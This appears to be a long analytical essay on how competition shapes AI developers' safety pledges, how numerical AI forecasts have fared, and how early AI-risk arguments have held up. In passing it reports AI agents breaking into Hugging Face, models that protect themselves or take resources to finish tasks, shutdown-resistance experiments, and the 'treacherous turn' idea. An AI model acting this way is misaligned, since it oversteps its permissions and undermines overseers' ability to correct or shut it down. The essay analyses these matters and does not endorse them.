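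Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes it to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

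Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its rivals. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will delay until it can too. If rivals are close and at least one cannot make that case, it makes no firm promise, though it says it would strongly consider pausing. In the race model, danger is also greatest when rivals are close.

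This is very direct evidence of competitive pressure, because a company founded with safety as a central aim weakened a promise and named its rivals as the reason. But companies have a motive to blame competitors for what they would have done anyway, and competition can't explain every weak policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies and calculated that a company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 54%, three times the median. At least one company had adopted each of those practices and was still competing, so most companies could probably have promised more and remained competitive.

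### Cases of restraint

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of its next model, Astra. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, roughly the ability to attack well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused some internal work to add stricter safeguards and delayed the wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 adds, in *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026), that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest model for two weeks and by 19 August had still not resumed its largest planned training run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the industry would eventually have to work together on common safety standards and that OpenAI would act alone until it did.

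OpenAI held back another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". In November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a delay to training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a delay to release. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, which suggests that investors didn't regard the delay as a disaster, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

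So it is false that companies in a close race never stop for safety. These cases are still compatible with the weaker claim that a close rival gives a company more to lose by stopping, because the delays were short and the circumstances unusual. OpenAI has since released Astra models. It acted only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that staff had received an alert in June and let the evaluation continue. After the break-in, OpenAI faced consequences for carelessness. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how some of its own researchers signed a petition to slow the race.

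According to Nolan's report, Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference may be partly due to ordinary caution about a new procedure, but presumably the company also still feels pressure not to wait longer while its rivals are free to go faster.

Amodei also thinks that competition can work in favour of safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. If so, safety practices help a company recruit, which is one way to reduce how much they slow it down. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates cite whatever they think Anthropic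 wants to hear, and objects that a leading company draws its rivals towards superintelligence as well as its safety practices. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

Biologists managed a more complete pause in the 1970s. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or spread cancer. Laboratories were competing for results, yet as far as anyone knows they all complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the researchers it funded. The technique was extremely valuable, and by 1978 scientists had used it to make human insulin in bacteria.

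Conditions then were much more favourable than they are for AI. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them relied on public grants, and an escaped microbe would probably have infected the researchers first. Researchers were competing mainly for scientific credit, and waiting delayed their work by months. AI companies are competing for far more money, and no single funder has similar influence over all of them.

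### Belief in an inevitable race

Some critics within the AI safety community argue that people who thought the AI race was inevitable did much to create it. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two helped found OpenAI that year. In 2021 several people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, hoping to develop AI more safely. Both groups could say the race had already begun, but each added a competitor to it.

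In the model, this reasoning is flawed because adding a team can increase the chance of disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and μ and *e* are both 1, a single team chooses complete safety. A second team raises the chance of disaster to 50%, and a third raises it to 67%. A founder who intends to be more careful than everybody else doesn't easily avoid this problem, because extra care makes the team less likely to win.

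People can also underestimate how much they contribute to a race. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker worried about risks from AI, gave OpenAI $30 million. That was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged, but more than a fifth of the roughly $130 million that donors eventually gave.

Defenders of these decisions can answer that Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and computing power kept getting cheaper, so somebody would have built powerful language models anyway. They can add that a developer that stays out loses its influence over those that don't. Both points are fair, but every developer can make them. If any one of three companies would have been enough to start a race, removing one would not have prevented it, but removing all three would have. Nobody can know how much later the race would have started without these decisions. Belief in an inevitable race probably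 affected when it began and how many companies joined. That belief is less likely to have created the incentive to compete, since the potential profits from AI would have attracted companies sooner or later.

Belief in a race can make the claim about competitive pressure truer, whereas the claim about shutdown may become less true if people believe it. Developers who expect rivals to cut corners on safety have a reason to do so first. Governments may reason the same way, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

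A developer with a close rival has more to lose by being cautious whenever being first is an advantage, care takes time and nobody enforces a common standard. This is true in any year and for any companies, but the strength of the incentive and its result vary. In the model, two teams face either a 50% chance of disaster or none, depending on how much they mind losing to each other. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but in November it announced a delay anyway.

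## How numerical forecasts of AI have fared

General claims about survival, resources and competition leave open when changes will happen and how large they will be. Forecasters try to answer both questions with dates and numbers, which anyone can later check.

The early record is poor. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates looked much like everybody else's. People in 1960 and 2000 can't both have had good evidence that it was about twenty years away. Any 15-to-25-year prediction made before 1987 had already failed by 2012.

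Recent forecasts mostly don't follow this pattern. If people always expected AI in twenty years, the expected date would move a year later every year. Between the two large surveys of researchers, it instead moved 13 years earlier in one year. But some forecast dates are still about as far off as ever. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments). In this survey, AGI meant a system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all desk work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happened, expected the agreement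 in 2050, 24 years after the survey.

### Benchmark scores

The best test of forecasting skill on AI so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, and forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and argument. The organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

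Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025, the cut-off for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them concerned how well AI would do on difficult tests. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

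| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further out. Dividing the experts' probability for each of the four results by the superforecasters', then multiplying the four ratios together, favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But multiplying assumes that the results are independent, and they plainly aren't, since language models improved faster than people expected and this raised all four scores. If we treat the results as a single surprise and use each group's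 average probability, the ratio is only about 2.5 to 1.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Superforecasters did better on climate technology, where both groups overestimated progress. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had predicted 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Superforecasters also expected less change than experts in AI, where this made them less accurate, so their caution may have been more a general habit than a judgement about either technology.

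Forecasts over a single year have gone better. The AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 answered. They were mostly junior, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation, published the analysis. The last column below divides the actual rise by the rise that the median forecaster expected, so 100% means the forecast was exactly right.

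| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
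| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% |

Belief in fast progress does not seem to explain these forecasters' success, since those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner, and if anything slightly better. The shorter interval is probably the main reason. Most of the starting scores also include OpenAI's o3 model, so one large jump had already happened before many people answered.

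Even short-range forecasts can go out of date quickly. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes an expert. In the spring round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before that round closed, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of 3.1 hours, which meant that about 84% of the expected rise had happened within three weeks.

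Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a similar experience with forecasts published in mid-January. By early March, the one for time horizons looked clearly too conservative to the author. Another forecast, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, seemed to have failed after AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems, but it turned out to be harder to grade than expected.

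### Short-range skill and long-range risk

Individual participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat two rules that need no expertise, which were to assume that nothing will change or to extend the current trend. They did easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

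A forecaster can therefore build a good record by ignoring rare disasters. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster correctly says 2% every year and another says 0%. Suppose each year's penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. In a year without a catastrophe, the first forecaster's penalty is 0.0004 and the second's is 0. If the catastrophe first happens in year 50, the first forecaster will have had the worse score for 49 years and will finish with a total penalty of 0.98, compared with 1.00 for the second.

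(A scoring rule based on logarithms would punish the 0% forecast without limit in year 50. It would still put the careless forecaster ahead until then.)

Sempere gives other reasons to doubt that short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts. People improve by making predictions and seeing the results, which they can't do often with questions that take twenty years to settle. The advice that "things change more slowly than you think" is good for predicting next month but may mislead over the next few decades. The choice of forecasters also affects the answer, since Sempere's own group, Samotsvety, expected more from AI than the superforecasters the institute recruited.

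Evidence about longer forecasts is thin. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, found in earlier research that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. In a later study, experts did fairly well at predicting slow-moving features of world politics 25 years ahead. Their mean squared error was 0.07, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%, but assuming no change works well for slow-moving features.

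The institute had hoped to learn from the 2022 tournament whose views on long-term risk deserve more trust. But the correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The underestimates of AI progress therefore don't show that the people most worried about extinction were right, and superforecasters' record on elections and wars isn't enough to dismiss the worry.

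In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on the panel put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. These are considered opinions from informed people, but no one has a record of accurate forecasts about events of this kind.

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

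### Grading a scenario

Surveys collect forecasts of separate quantities, while a scenario combines them into one story. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). In it, the AIs of a fictional leading American company, "OpenBrain", take over the company's programming and then its research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027.

The *AI 2027* writers considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Scott Alexander, one of the writers, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed. On that reading, there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move faster than the scenario, and the writers should have expected them to move more slowly.

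*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the quantities in the AI 2027 scenario were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was clearly too high. The best score was expected to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue met the forecast, at a yearly rate of about $20 billion compared with the predicted $18 billion. Its market value reached $500 billion as predicted, but by October instead of June. AI agents sold as personal assistants appeared on time and struggled to attract many users, as predicted.

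The overall 65% depends on the averaging method. The grade covered 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. Averaging within each category first, so that computing power counts only once, gives between 58% and 66%. Averaging all 15 directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project sensibly prefers the lower figures, even though they make the forecast look worse, because its main uncertainty is how much AI capability a given amount of computing power will produce.

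In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. It had also dropped older predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and with them the SWE-bench miss, which may explain some of the apparent improvement. The largest remaining error was about how much the public would care about AI, though the graders wondered whether they had picked a bad survey to measure it.

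A low grade can also reflect a revised estimate of the past. The February grade for how much AI speeds up AI software research was only 17%. One of the scenario's writers explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025, when the scenario begins. The writers had therefore overestimated the starting point, which is a different mistake from overestimating the rate of change.

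The people grading these forecasts usually have some stake in the result. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and helped with Epoch AI's analysis, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored its own tournament. Having a stake doesn't make the grades dishonest, and the AI Futures Project published its misses and calculations and noted that one prediction had been easy because it was already true in April 2025. But graders still have to choose which predictions to count and how to interpret the vague ones.

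Outsiders have to make the same choices, as an attempt to grade *Situational Awareness* shows. This June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Two years later, an outside grader assessed eight of the essay's main predictions, with Claude doing much of the research and drafting. Three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to judge. Spending on data centres had exceeded Aschenbrenner's projection.

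The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret methods. By mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind. A defender of Aschenbrenner could correctly say that the very best models are still secret, and on that narrower reading the prediction would have passed. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's advice that the United States should lock down its laboratories depends on the lead lasting.

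### Order and timing

The AI Futures Project used its grade, which put progress at 65% of the predicted pace, to revise its dates. *AI 2027* had predicted superintelligence by the end of 2027, 33 months after it was published. At the slower pace, those 33 months of events would take about 51 months, which moves superintelligence to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to mid-2030. This method assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their timing.

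The measured quantities moved at very different speeds, which can change the order of events in a way that a uniform delay would not. Suppose a scenario puts event A in month 12 and event B in month 15. If progress towards A runs at 65% of the expected pace while progress towards B is on schedule, A arrives in month 18 or 19, after B.

In the scenario, an AI from early 2027 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies of it can look for weaknesses at the same time. Something close to this happened roughly a year early. Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself. Scores on ordinary programming tests, however, had risen more slowly than in the scenario.

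In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but in February the AI Futures Project put the actual lead among American companies at two months at most. In August it judged that "China Wakes Up", the section in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, had not yet come true. The prediction that China's best models would be about six months behind was close to the actual gap of around seven months.

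These differences could affect how the scenario ends. A company with a nine-month lead can pause for a few months to make its systems safer and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would probably lose first place. Moving every event in *AI 2027* later would not capture this effect.

The scenario's main sequence, from automated programming to automated research to superintelligence, has held so far, and the AI Futures Project thought the scenario's early-2026 section, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. Getting this much right is less impressive than it might seem, because programming is part of AI research, so AI can hardly automate all of the research before it automates the programming. The claim that superintelligence quickly follows is much more informative, but nobody can assess it yet.

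A scenario can get the order of events right but the dates wrong, as *AI 2027* partly does. But we should give it credit for the order only when the events could plausibly have happened in a different sequence.

### Dates that keep moving

The same forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The forecast was for AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. In August, he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

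Then in November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Since October 2025, scores on a combined index of Anthropic's internal tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this implies that progress is roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution.

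Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4%. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also put the chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. About six months before the update, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had predicted 2050 for a fairly similar milestone, though those experts had not seen METR's results.

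The surprise is also a reason to trust the model less. In August its makers had used three measures to estimate when programming would be automated: the speed-up AI gives programmers, the revenue of AI companies, and METR's time horizons. All three gave similar dates, which the makers took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. But the three estimates fed into the same model of how AI speeds up research, which METR's results called into question. As Orzack and Sober objected to Levins, methods that share an assumption can agree and still all be wrong.

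METR's figures are uncertain too. Its estimate of the rise in speed since October 2025 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions are. At the low end, if AI accounted for 80% of the rise, its contribution would be a speed-up of only 1.08 times. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report.

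Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with what people were inferring from them, and raises objections in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). One is that companies may have progressed faster because they had more computing power for experiments, rather than for training. Another is that faster AI research need not lead quickly to AI that outperforms people at everything, since progress elsewhere may need data that is slow to collect. METR's results are evidence about research at one company, so anyone who already expected slow data collection to be an obstacle has no reason to change their mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts shorter timelines but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen that year.

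Forecasters who learn something surprising ought to revise their forecasts, even by a lot, and the AI Futures Project said in advance that it would move its dates in both directions. But its dates have moved by a year or more several times since *AI 2027* appeared, so there is a fair chance they will move that much again before the end of 2027.

### Which way the errors lean

Across these records, the errors vary with the kind of thing people were predicting.

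| Type of forecast | Too low or too late | Too high or too early |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Speed-up of AI research by November 2026, if METR is right | Many predictions of human-level AI from before 1987; the pace of *AI 2027* up to August 2026 |
| Benchmark scores | All four AI results in the 2022 tournament; Cybench and OSWorld in 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, in both *AI 2027* and the 2025 survey |
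| Revenue | The 2025 survey, by nearly half; *AI 2027*, slightly | *Situational Awareness* |
| Adoption and attention | No clear case | Public concern about AI, in both *AI 2027* and the 2025 survey |
| Policy and rivalry | Government limits on a model, on a loose reading | China merging its AI projects; open models fading |

Since 2022, forecasts of what AI can do have more often been too low than too high, especially those by people not particularly committed to fast progress. Results on SWE-bench show that enthusiasts can predict too much progress. Companies work hard to do well on this test, and several forecasters in the 2025 survey gave that as a reason to expect a high score.

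Forecasts of AI revenue have been both too high and too low. Aschenbrenner sketched a scenario in which revenue reached an annual rate of about $100 billion by mid-2026, but AI companies were well short of that in the spring. The 2025 forecasters guessed too low, partly because the AI Digest gave them an outdated starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold.

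Forecasters who expected AI to improve quickly were usually wrong about how other people would respond. They thought that by now voters would be more alarmed and the Chinese government would have taken charge of AI development. This may be because benchmark scores and revenue follow trends that forecasters can extend, while a political response depends on events, personalities and whatever else is in the news. But the sample is small, and the survey question about the country's top problem can understate concern, since someone can worry a great deal about AI and still name the cost of living.

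Policy forecasts are also the hardest to score. In May and June 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028 and 50% by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. Someone who had told a minister to expect government intervention that summer would have been right about what mattered, but the panel's organisers would not have scored that forecast as correct.

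## How the early general arguments about AI have fared

Between 2006 and 2014, when AI systems could do little outside narrow tasks, a few writers argued that a far more capable AI might be extremely dangerous. They made general claims about advanced AI, and also guessed specifically what technology it would use, who would build it and when. Comparing how the two kinds of claim have fared helps test whether general claims do better. Because the same people made both, often in the same text, differences in forecasters' ability can't explain any difference in results.

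### Three texts

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) described a path to catastrophe in which researchers accumulate working algorithms until they have an AI, lack a deep understanding of how the whole system works, and believe it will be friendly anyway. The part about understanding describes modern AI well, since developers train models whose behaviour they can't explain by examining their internals.

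In the same chapter, Yudkowsky also guessed wrong about the technology. Some early researchers had believed that a neural network would be intelligent if they trained it by backpropagation, a method that repeatedly adjusts the network's connections to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky thought this was wishful thinking, closer to alchemy than to engineering. All the leading AI models are now neural networks trained this way. The chapter uses alchemy as an example of something that doesn't work, which weakens the defense that alchemy is a fair name for work nobody understands.

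Omohundro argued that advanced AIs of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The experiments on shutdown and shortcuts only partly support this. He also expected AIs that improve themselves to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions. This prediction remains untested, because although today's language models contain no explicit utility function, none of them can freely redesign itself.

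Yudkowsky and Omohundro disagreed about whether anyone could make claims this general. In his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky warned against statements about all possible minds because two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Two years later, Omohundro made such a statement, using economic theory to argue that the differences between designs mostly wouldn't matter.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a much wider audience. One of its best-known ideas is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win. The general claim is that good behaviour by a weak AI is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave. Bostrom also wrote that if programs for the board game Go kept improving at their recent rate, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Google DeepMind's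 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, less than two years after the book came out.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one small group could take over the world by building an AI that improves itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprinted the posts with a transcript of a live debate from June 2011. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.)

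Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve those same tools until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had set out to build tools that would help build better tools, and understood long before most people what such tools would look like. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

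Yudkowsky thought the rise of human intelligence was a better guide to AI's future than the history of office software. As Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, describes the argument in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a small improvement in brain structure separates people from chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees do no science, so a small improvement to an AI might also matter enormously. In the live debate, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for this scenario. He expected a small team to add some deep insights to published research and build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He also observed that AI projects borrowed little from one another, much as species don't exchange genes.

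Events have fit Hanson's view better on that last point. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and the best open Chinese models were only months behind the American leaders by mid-2026. Computing power and data have also mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected. But Hanson's picture doesn't fit very well either, because a handful of companies make the leading models, and one general method of training has replaced many of the specialised programs that people used to write.

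People still disagree about who won the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side fits the past decade better, while Yudkowsky claims to have done better than Hanson. They give different weight to different parts of a very long exchange. It is also still unknown whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would dominate more of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did, which is the question the audience voted on in 2011.

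| Source | Claim | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2006 | General: people may build powerful AI without understanding how it works | Developers can't work out a model's behaviour from its parts | Held |
| Yudkowsky, 2006 | Specific: expecting intelligence from networks trained by backpropagation is like alchemy | All the leading models are such networks | Failed |
| Omohundro, 2008 | General: advanced AIs tend to protect themselves and acquire resources | Models sometimes do so to finish a task, with little sign of a lasting drive | Mixed |
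| Omohundro, 2008 | Specific: AIs that improve themselves will express their goals as utility functions | No AI can yet redesign itself freely | Untested |
| Bostrom, 2014 | General: good behaviour by a weak AI is poor evidence about a strong one | No AI has been strong enough to take control | Untested |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Specific: Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in under two years | Failed |
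| Yudkowsky in the debate | General: AI that can improve AI will set off an intelligence explosion | AI now speeds up AI research, but there has been no explosion | Untested |
| Yudkowsky in the debate | Specific: a small team will do it in a basement | The leading developers have large staffs and huge data centres | Failed |
| Hanson in the debate | General: powerful tools need many small insights from a large community | Many groups contributed, but one design and more computing power did much of the work | Mixed |
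| Hanson in the debate | Specific: Cyc, a hand-built store of everyday knowledge, is a good approach to AI | Garfinkel calls it a clear dead end | Failed |

Four of the five specific claims failed, and none of the five general claims did. However, only one of the general claims held. The other four have had mixed results or have been impossible to test so far, so the main advantage of the general claims is that they are harder to refute.

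How well the early arguments have fared also depends on which claims are assessed. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter imagines that a promising AI prototype attracts another $100 million of investment, which buys a thousand times as much computing power. Something like this specific guess came true, on a much larger scale. (Yudkowsky doubted that the extra hardware would make the AI anything like a thousand times more intelligent.) The general claim that AI would improve very abruptly has done badly so far, since the public has watched language models get better for years.

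### The right problem and the wrong technology

In the summer of 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Luke Muehlhauser asked Claude to read several of these documents and judge how far-sighted they were. Muehlhauser used to run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. In his summary, Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter and Bostrom's book were both mostly right about the general nature of the problem but mostly wrong about that of the technology. People have now observed some of the drives Omohundro described, but in AIs unlike the ones he expected.

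An AI model wrote the assessments behind this summary, and Muehlhauser did not check them. They are a reasonable starting point for an argument but shouldn't count as independent evidence. The summary roughly agrees with the table, except that "mostly right" seems generous for a problem whose most important parts nobody can test yet.

The right policy also depended on the technology. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that people lacked only the knowledge to build dangerous AI, and did not need large visible installations like the centrifuges that enrich uranium. If so, restricting supercomputers would do little good. But the most capable models now need enormous data centres of specialised chips, which governments can see, count and refuse to export. Someone who accepted both the general warning and the technical guess would have ignored chip restrictions, one of the few practical ways to slow AI down.

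Some of the general claims depended on technical ones. Garfinkel points out that the classic arguments usually began with the claim that AI would improve very suddenly, and their case for danger relied on it. If the improvement is gradual, people may have time to notice a misaligned system and correct it, and no single AI will necessarily get far ahead. Gradual improvement therefore weakens the argument that the first superintelligence will face no serious opposition, but not the argument that most goals give an AI a reason to keep running, which doesn't depend on speed.

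### Credit and blame

In April 2026, Dylan Matthews argued that these writers deserve credit by admitting to a mistake. In 2015 Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to help others. Many of them wanted to talk about AI, and Matthews wrote an article worrying that a technology that didn't exist was distracting them from helping the world's poorest people. Neither the transformer nor OpenAI existed yet.

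Matthews reasoned in part that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream institutions would be preparing for it. Computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, and banks and insurers would be getting ready for a shock. They weren't, and Matthews took this as evidence against the worry. Matthews now thinks that these institutions were bad at prediction, or had little reason to try, and has much more trust in the people who did worry.

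This is a good argument for taking the group seriously. It is weaker as support for their particular beliefs about danger. Matthews gives them credit for being open to the idea that AI might be hugely important, and says that they disagreed with one another about the risks, then as now. So their success is evidence that AI matters, which few people still doubt. It tells us much less about whether a superintelligence would turn on its makers. (Matthews has since joined Open Philanthropy, now renamed, so is not a neutral judge.)

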